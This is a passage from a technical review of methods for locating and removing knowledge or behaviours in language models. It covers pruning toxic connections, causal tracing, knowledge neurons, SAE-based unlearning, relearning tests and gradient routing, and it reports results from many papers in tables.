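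This search tests many cuts together while later parts of the network respond to them, so a set of cuts would not improve the objective if it activated backup components that fully restored the toxic predictions. It is enough to find a few connections on which the output depends, without recognising a toxic component or finding every part that represents toxicity.

The search found 12 connections to cut with zero-ablation, and 84 in a separate run with mean-ablation.

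| Treatment | Toxicity of continuations | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

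(The starting score equals the one for GPT-2 medium only by coincidence, since the model, prompts and rating tool are different.)

Cutting 12 connections reduced toxicity by 28%, and cutting 84 reduced it by 38%, with little or no loss on ordinary text. Toxicity appears to fall more on the worst prompts, but Li and colleagues selected those prompts because the original model's output had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. If the model samples its output at random, toxicity on those prompts would probably fall somewhat on a second run even without any cuts.

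Fine-tuning on the same two kinds of text almost eliminated toxic output, but the model then predicted ordinary text badly whenever toxic text came before it. The cuts avoided this damage but left much more toxicity.

The loss on toxic text suggests that the cuts did not remove the model's knowledge of abusive language. Li and colleagues defined success as a high loss on such text, but the loss rose by less than 2% with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84. The edited models therefore wrote less abuse while predicting abusive text about as well as before. This may be enough if the aim is a more polite model, but it is a weaker result than unlearning. The team reported neither a comparison with random cuts nor a relearning test.

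### Removing a skill by comparing activity

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a much broader ability, writing computer code. Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron the score

score = importance on unwanted text / (importance on wanted text + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They usually measured importance by the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign. A neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 9. One that averages 3.0 and 1.5 scores only 2, so it survives longer although it is more active on code. This protects neurons that both kinds of text use. However, the score measures activity and not effect, so it can also favour neurons that are rarely active on ordinary text and contribute little to coding.

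The team removed the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until none were left. Recalculating can reveal backups. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested, the accuracy of next-token predictions changed as follows:

| General accuracy lost | Coding accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 35% |
| 20% | about 80% |

As pruning removed the first 5% of general accuracy, coding performance fell about seven times as much. Over the next 15%, it fell only about three times as much as general accuracy, as one would expect if the most specialised neurons are pruned first. When perplexity on general text doubled, perplexity on code rose 64-fold. Pruning never eliminated coding ability while leaving everything else intact.

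How well pruning separates two skills depends on the skills and on which parts one removes. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. The next table gives the largest gap during pruning, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

| Model | MLP neurons pruned | Attention neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|
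| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Attention neurons here are the individual entries of a head's output before the head writes to the running sum. Removing whole heads separated the skills less well than removing either attention or MLP neurons. Of the four models, only Pythia was trained without dropout, and its MLP neurons were the least separable. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to create more redundancy and make skills harder to separate. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that dropout caused the difference.

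The team also applied the method to toxic comments. Removing 6.5% of the attention neurons from GPT-2 Large reduced the rate of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced the rate from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But each toxicity rate comes from 1,000 continuations of a single prompt, so the number of toxic continuations in Llama fell from about 15 to none.

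The margin for error was also small. A second pruning step of the same size reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to zero and raised its perplexity above 100,000. The team suspects that the method removed a few critical MLP neurons, since pruning only attention neurons did not cause this. They think pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour completely, but they did not test whether the model could relearn it because retraining was too expensive.

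### Separability in newer and larger models

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found no common location for toxicity. One of their methods, which selects layers where toxic prompts produce stronger gradients than neutral ones, picked early layers in TinyLlama and late ones in Llama-3.2-3B. According to one of the two automatic raters, editing the selected MLPs reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, but editing the attention layers increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that disturbing attention may trigger refusals that the rater misclassifies as toxic. In any case, a strong response to toxic text did not reliably indicate that editing a layer would help.

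In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead select attention heads by estimating whether each is necessary and sufficient for toxic output. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than earlier methods.

The strongest evidence for separability concerns harmful answers in general, including hate speech, malware and instructions for violence. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned single weights in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They score each weight W by

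W × (gradient of the loss with respect to W),

averaged over harmful answers from a jailbroken model (one tricked or altered so that it no longer refuses). A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answers less likely. The team prunes the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also matter for harmless tasks.

They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, as many as three to seven MLP neurons contain, though the removed weights were not confined to a few neurons. The models gave far fewer harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak and kept most of their general abilities. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models refused more harmless requests. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. Removing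 weights chosen for one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

This separation seems to depend on earlier safety training. For the same reduction in harm, models that had learned to refuse harmful requests lost much less general ability than their versions from before that training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation with its ability to refuse disabled. Across OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, the separation emerged gradually and grew most after preference training. This may help explain why narrow removal looks more successful here than in GPT-2, which had no such training, although the method and the target also differ.

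The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Brief training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore conclude that pruning disrupted how the models produce such answers but did not erase the knowledge behind them. When they used the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from the models' other abilities.

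## Removing facts from language models by finding where they sit

Orgad and colleagues could not separate a model's factual knowledge from its other abilities. A single fact is a much narrower target, and many editing methods try to find the layers, neurons or weights that store it before changing anything. How well this works depends on what counts as removal, because changing the answer a model gives is fairly easy, but making sure the old answer is no longer in the weights is much harder.

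### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing estimates how much of a fact each part of a running model carries. Given the text "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the text and save its intermediate results.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
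3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved results at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and record how far the probability recovers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy).

If restoring some MLP outputs raised the probability to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about one half.

ROME rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. Its developers used average tracing results to decide which layer to edit, and chose layer 6 for GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the success of an edit for individual facts. They took 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J knew, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They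 scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6 the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

However, these figures left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures in the last layer. The team also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to removing a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain,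 but it never explained more than an additional 3.2%. It explained the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the running sum. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them do. Tracing may still correctly show where the information is during a run, but it doesn't identify the best place to edit.

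All these scores measure the probability of an answer. If an edit works by overriding a fact stored in another layer, the original fact remains, and deleting it would still require knowing where it is. The results are therefore evidence against using tracing to guide changes to a model's answers, but they leave its use for erasing facts largely untested.

### Facts with more than one sufficient set of neurons

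An editor would not need to override a fact if they could find and suppress every neuron that stores it. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that this may require finding several distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact. At least one set must be active for the model to get the fact right. The paper calls these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, where "degenerate" means that different structures do the same job.

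The search starts from "knowledge neurons", which an attribution method (a way of estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an answer) has linked to the fact. It then suppresses each neuron separately. If suppressing a neuron doesn't significantly lower the answer's probability, that neuron becomes a candidate, because another set of neurons may compensate for its loss. A neuron that does nothing would also pass this step, so the evidence has to come from suppressing several candidates together. As with the digit classifier, a joint effect would not by itself establish redundancy.

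*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) uses a more demanding definition. Activating any one of the sets must be enough for the model to express the fact, and suppressing all of them must prevent it. The first condition resembles Mueller's suggestion to force a component to be active and see whether it is sufficient. That condition is weaker than the strict overdetermination he had not found in large language models, because a model can still express a fact when the fact's probability has fallen. The paper takes its facts from TempLama, a collection of dated statements such as which COVID-19 variant was dominant in September 2021.

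Both papers get their initial list of neurons from an attribution method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, object to treating such a list as the true location of a fact. Nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores anything, so comparing the list with another localisation method's results shows only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni and colleagues also cite evidence that different memorised texts largely share the neurons found by attribution.

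This objection applies to knowledge neurons in general. The activation and suppression tests partly address it because they change the model's behaviour. But if the neurons are shared, suppressing them could stop the model from stating a fact by damaging its recall more widely. Checking this requires testing other facts after each suppression, and also rewording the questions about the same fact, since the new wording might use neurons outside the list.

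### Looking up a fact and expressing it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that localisation can work if it finds the right stage of recall. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the running sum. The paper calls this stage fact lookup. In the next stage, attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs read the sport and turn it into an answer at the end of the text.

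Methods such as causal tracing select components by their effect on the final answer, so they tend to pick out the extraction stage. Suppose an editor changes this stage so that the model completes "Fact: this athlete plays the sport of" with "golf". The lookup stage still adds "basketball" to the running sum, and the model may retrieve it through other components when given a multiple-choice question. Further training could also repair the original extraction route. If the editor changes the lookup stage instead, later components should no longer have access to the old answer.

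To find the lookup stage for 1,567 athletes in three sports, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so the team used path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and measures the effect on the answer. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then looked for the MLPs that most strongly affect the answer through that stage.

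This method doesn't require knowing which neurons store a particular athlete's sport. The edit can change all the layers in the lookup stage, so it can reach several copies of a fact as long as they are all in those layers.

The team then fine-tuned only the chosen components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained the models to give a false answer for the selected facts while still giving correct answers for other facts and predicting general text well. The sets of components chosen by tracing, by lookup and at random contained equal numbers of parameters.

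When the task was to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, editing the lookup stage produced the new answer on multiple-choice questions more often than any other choice of components, by a margin of more than 40%. Editing the components found by tracing was often no better than updating the whole model. On CounterFact, editing the lookup stage also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and it changed fewer similar facts that should have stayed the same.

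The team next retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned with causal tracing, compared with about 20% with lookup editing. If these figures are accuracies, 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. A score that low suggests that the model was still giving many of the false answers it had learned, and isn't evidence that the original knowledge survived.

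The retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks. In another, the team relabelled every basketball player as a golfer. A model retrained on the correct sport for half of these players can guess "basketball" for the rest, so recovering accuracy doesn't show that it remembered their sports. On CounterFact, none of the edited models recovered any accuracy, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

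Linear probes showed a similar pattern for the athletes. In the early layers of models edited by tracing, the probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. They identified it least often after lookup editing. This is partly a result of the design, because the team chose the lookup layers by finding where such probes begin to succeed. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

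### Whether the located weights matter

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question whether removing a fact requires finding the weights that store it. They tried to make two models forget 10% of TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. Three existing localisation methods each selected the 10% of MLP value vectors that seemed most relevant. In both models, updating a random 10% balanced forgetting and retention better than updating the vectors selected by any of the three methods.

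The methods might have located the facts wrongly, so the team built a case in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained a model on the facts to be kept, then taught it the facts to be forgotten by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then made the model unlearn those facts by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The table gives the area under the curve of retention against forgetting during unlearning, averaged over five runs, where higher is better. Its rows are four unlearning methods that train the model further. WGA is a form of gradient ascent, which makes the answers to be forgotten less likely. NPO and DPO treat those answers as rejected ones, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the target text.

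| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: same vectors | Llama-3.1-8B: other vectors | OLMo2-7B: same vectors | OLMo2-7B: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues then trained the vectors to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the facts. This worked about as well with the other vectors as with the vectors that had learned the facts. The team concludes that changing any of several regions may make a model forget.

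This seriously challenges the idea that restricting an edit to the right weights protects everything else. It conflicts less directly with Guo and colleagues' results, because the random sets in this experiment were spread throughout the model, so both sets probably included vectors from the lookup layers. The scores also don't include a relearning test. If the other vectors cancel what the original ones add, the model's outputs will look as if the fact had gone, although the original vectors still contain it.

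Boglioni and colleagues tested this difference in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, where they also decided beforehand where facts would go. They used profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as birth cities and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept. Each group was assigned a random 5% of the weights eligible for this restriction, and text about that group could update only those weights, while general text could update all the eligible weights. This is a form of gradient routing, which controls where a network learns something during training.

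The leading unlearning methods performed well when judged by the models' outputs, but they changed many of the wrong weights, and the details they were meant to remove could resurface. A simple gradient-based method, when given the correct locations, erased the details strongly and made them hard to recover. Targeting the right weights may therefore be important for erasing a detail from a model, even if it matters little for stopping the model from stating it.

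But this result comes from a favourable case, because the profiles to be forgotten and those to be kept had separate weights by design. Ordinary training doesn't separate them this way, so even if an editor knew every weight that held a fact, many of those weights might also hold something worth keeping.

### Biology knowledge and SAE features

SAE features offer another way to separate unwanted knowledge from the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use them to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about such knowledge.

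Gemma-2b-it answered 44% of the questions correctly, but with four options, guessing would get about 25% right. The team therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This left 172 questions (13.5%) for which there was good evidence that the model knew the answer.

One feature responded to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues studied its effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model originally answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Whenever the feature was active, they replaced its value with a fixed number:

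| Value given to the feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer starts to lose probability to one wrong answer |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |

Zero-ablation therefore failed, although the feature's label matched the subject of the question. Other features may have carried the same information, since feature splitting can divide one concept among several features, or the model may not have needed this feature for the question. Setting the feature to a large negative value can outweigh what other features still supply, so Karvonen and colleagues considered zero-ablation the more demanding test. SHIFT used zero-ablation successfully on gender, but it removed dozens of features at once, chosen by their estimated effects.

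The model's confidence in a wrong answer also shows that this isn't ordinary forgetting. A model that didn't know the answer would guess right in about 6 of the 24 orders. The intervention made the model fail in 19, so it was still right in 5, which is close to chance. But this number varied from 2 to 24 between features and questions, and the team was unsure whether the edit destroyed information or replaced it with a different answer.

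To affect many questions at once, the team looked for features that were often active on text related to bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. They set the top 10, 20 or 50 to negative values in Gemma-2-2b-it. Using 10 features harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text less than using 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference to the model's performance on unrelated exam questions.

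The team compared these edits with RMU. Both methods could lower the biology score to similar levels. The SAE edits harmed answers on history, geography, computer science and human ageing more than RMU did, but harmed predictions of web text less. Which method looks better therefore depends on how side effects are measured, although the team concluded that SAE-based unlearning was not yet competitive.

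Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features might act only as detectors, in which case a large disturbance in any direction, applied whenever biology appears, could lower the score. They used the same features as triggers but pushed a random feature to a negative value instead. In Gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, so the direction of the disturbance mattered. In Gemma-2b-it, it worked about as well as pushing the real features, so there the edit may have depended mainly on recognising the subject and disrupting the model.

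*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) continues this approach with other rules for setting the features' values. It also compares the unwanted text with legitimate biology text, and discards any feature active on more than about 0.01% of the legitimate text. Farrell and colleagues' example threshold was 1% of Wikipedia text. A stricter threshold should protect legitimate biology better, but it also excludes features that legitimate and hazardous biology share, and hazardous knowledge may depend on some of these.

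These edits change feature values only while the model runs. They leave the weights unchanged, so all the original knowledge remains in the model. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the approach could still help prevent harmful outputs when a company runs the model and users can reach it only through an online interface.

### Testing whether a fact is gone

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a fact is gone either. A relearning test is meant to check this, but as with VGG-19 and DistilBERT, the retraining itself may teach the model what it had lost.

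Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this ambiguity by testing the model on facts that don't appear in the retraining data. They first define removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has fully removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those of a model that had learned the other year. In mathematical notation,

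I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divide them into two sets, T and V. They make the model unlearn both sets, retrain it on T, and measure its accuracy on V. Retraining on T doesn't teach the model the facts in V, so if accuracy on V returns, the model must have kept those facts in some form, and retraining must have undone whatever was stopping it from using them.

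The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, makes the unwanted facts less likely while training the model to keep predicting other text well. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For each type of fact, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others, and then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

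For facts the model learned during its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that preserved the model's other abilities. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, most of the facts about years came back.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

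The result was different for facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves by fine-tuning it on invented names and birth years. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25% to 30%, so these methods may have removed almost everything. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to reverse, although the researchers had only one dataset of this kind.

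This affects how much weight to give other experiments. Lee and colleagues also trained their models on the facts shortly before unlearning them. Boglioni and colleagues mixed their profiles with billions of tokens of ordinary training text, which is closer to how models normally learn, but they too added the facts to a model that had already been trained. Tests on the sports facts and CounterFact are more realistic in this respect, because the models had learned those facts before the experiments began.

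Deeb and Roger also checked that their test measures what it should. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so T taught it little about V. In another check, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

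Failing to recover the facts is weaker evidence than recovering them. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on T might not recover V even though all the facts were still present. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Neurons that suppress an intact fact

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the facts return because unlearning often leaves the neurons that support a fact in place and trains other neurons to oppose them. It calls these opposing neurons spurious unlearning neurons. Unlike the backup components in self-repair, which appear as soon as a component is removed, they result from training and work against the original answer.

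The team measures a neuron's influence on an answer by

influence = activation × slope,

where the slope is how fast the answer's probability P rises as the activation rises (∂P/∂h, if h is the activation). A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. A neuron here is any single entry in the vectors inside the model's attention and MLP blocks.

Yang and colleagues compare these influences before and after unlearning. For each neuron, they take its strongest positive influence over all the tokens in a question, calculate how much it has fallen, and average over the forgotten facts. They do the same for the growth in its strongest negative influence. In an invented example, one neuron's influence falls from +0.60 to +0.55, while another's goes from −0.05 to −0.50. The model may stop giving the answer, but most of the change is suppression, because the negative influence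 has grown by 0.45 while the positive influence has fallen by only 0.05.

This pattern appeared in most of the unlearning methods tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, the new negative influences were mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens to attend to. This suggests that the model was cutting the connection between a question and the information needed to answer it.

A second test supports this interpretation. The team checked whether the intermediate result at each layer favoured the true answer or a random alternative. A model that had lost the fact should favour the true answer about half the time. After gradient difference, some later layers favoured it only about 20% of the time. Because this is so far below half, the model must still have some information about which answer is right.

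The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

loss = gradient-difference loss + λ Σ (previous influence − current influence)².

The sum covers the parts of the model with a negative influence on the forgotten facts. If their influence changes between training steps, the loss rises, so the easiest way left to lower the answer's probability is to weaken the parts that support it. To save computation, the team calculates this influence for individual weights instead of neurons. If the penalty's strength, λ, is too low, much of the knowledge returns after retraining, and if it is too high, the model loses facts it should keep.

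The main experiment used facts about celebrities that the models already knew. After unlearning, the team retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. In a separate run, they retrained it on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the facts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten facts. All the models scored zero on them before retraining.

| Method | Llama, 10% retrained | Llama, 30% retrained | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, 10% retrained | Qwen, 30% retrained | Qwen, general instructions |
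|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

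SSIUU had the lowest score in every column. It also preserved other facts about celebrities better than gradient difference did (84.7% against 81.0% in Llama, and 75.9% against 62.1% in Qwen). KLUE, the localised method in this comparison, uses gradient difference to update only the 10% of MLP neurons that seem to hold the facts. After retraining on 10% or 30% of the facts, more of them returned with KLUE than with ordinary gradient difference.

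The questions have three possible answers, so guessing would get a third of them right. No Llama model scored higher than this after training on general instructions, so those results don't show that any knowledge returned. Scores after retraining on some of the forgotten facts are often well above a third, which is much better evidence that knowledge returned. But the forget set contained only about 33 facts, and the team left out any that a model still answered correctly after unlearning, so a difference of a few percentage points may come from a single fact.

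SSIUU had a smaller advantage on TOFU, which uses invented authors. Scores here measure how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct text, so lower is better. After retraining on 10% of the forgotten facts, SSIUU scored 31.8, compared with 43.7 for KLUE and 45.4 for gradient difference. After training on general instructions, it scored 21.1, slightly worse than gradient difference at 21.0 and RMU at 20.3.

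The influence measure depends on the slope of a probability, which is close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1, so a neuron's measured influence can change simply because the model has become more or less certain. Like ablating one neuron at a time, the measure can also miss redundant copies and inactive backups. An unlearning method could therefore reduce all the positive influence the team can measure and still leave a copy of the fact that becomes active later.

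## Training methods that do not depend on finding every copy

Unlearning a fact often leaves copies of it in the weights, and developers have no reliable way to find them all. Developers who can train the network or a new one don't have to look for them. They can gather the knowledge into a few chosen parameters during training and delete those afterwards, keep the topic out of the training data, or train a second network to imitate the first one's outputs without copying its weights.

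### Gathering knowledge in parameters chosen in advance

After each batch of text, training works backwards from the prediction error to calculate a gradient for every weight, then uses the gradient to adjust the weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed this backward step so that chosen text can adjust only chosen weights. If a component v feeds into later components u, the gradient that reaches v is

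g(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where ∂u/∂v is how strongly u responds to v. The mask α is a number that the developer sets for each connection and each piece of text. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks the gradient. The forward calculation stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

In an invented example, a model's score for a dangerous answer is a + b. The developer plans to keep weight a and delete weight b. Both start at 0, the target score on the training text is 1, and each training step moves every unmasked weight by half the remaining error.

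| Training | a | b | Score | Score after deleting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two steps with a masked | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two steps with a masked, then one ordinary step | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

Ordinary training puts half of the knowledge in a, where it survives the deletion. In the last row, a dangerous text later appears without a label. By then b already predicts most of the text, so only a small error remains and a learns little. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. It requires b to be active on the unlabelled text. They also tested DEMix, which gives each topic its own block of neurons and runs only one block at a time. Deleting the unwanted topic's block worked only when every relevant text had a label.

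In one experiment, they looked directly for leftover copies. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder trained on only the second half produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, which means the second half contained very little information about those digits. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since a network trained on just one of the two sets of digits still produced a code good enough to reconstruct the other set.

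Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a language model of 28 million parameters and routed the unwanted text to them. They trained the model on simple children's stories and treated any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland (20% of the data) as unwanted. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the extra neurons removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the topic hardest to relearn. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text the team routed.

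A test on a model of 700 million parameters gave less clear results. The team routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially did more damage to general text than to biology. The team then repaired the model on web text and briefly retrained it on two biology papers. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology papers, but only 0.03 above on web text. The lasting damage was therefore mostly to biology, though retraining on two papers is a weak test of whether the model can relearn what was removed.

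### Selective gradient masking and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The earlier method blocks the gradient at a neuron's output, which also cuts it off from everything before that neuron, and unwanted text can still change the matrix that follows. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It treats text in three ways:

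| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the removable ones |
| Labelled as safe | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training the network on safe text with the removable parameters left out makes it able to work without them. In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. The removable parameters in each layer were those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons.

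To measure the effect of missing labels, the team calculated *leakage* by comparing the edited model's loss on Spanish with the losses of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the edited model's loss was about the same as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage was therefore about 0.7% (965,000 divided by 144 million). Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. The edited models' leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of labels missing, and it fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

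The labels in this test were missing at random, which probably favours absorption. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of text, such as biology discussed in computer code. The removable parameters would then absorb it only if other examples had taught them to respond to that kind of text.

The second experiment had more natural labelling errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles on other subjects. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, the share of its training that an ordinary model could have skipped and still performed as well.

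| Knowledge tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM's penalty on biology itself was 99%, compared with 95% and 96% for the filters. The filters improved general knowledge because they replaced the removed articles with more text on other topics. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was small (6% elsewhere in the paper), but SGTM lost far more knowledge of the related sciences than the weak filter did.

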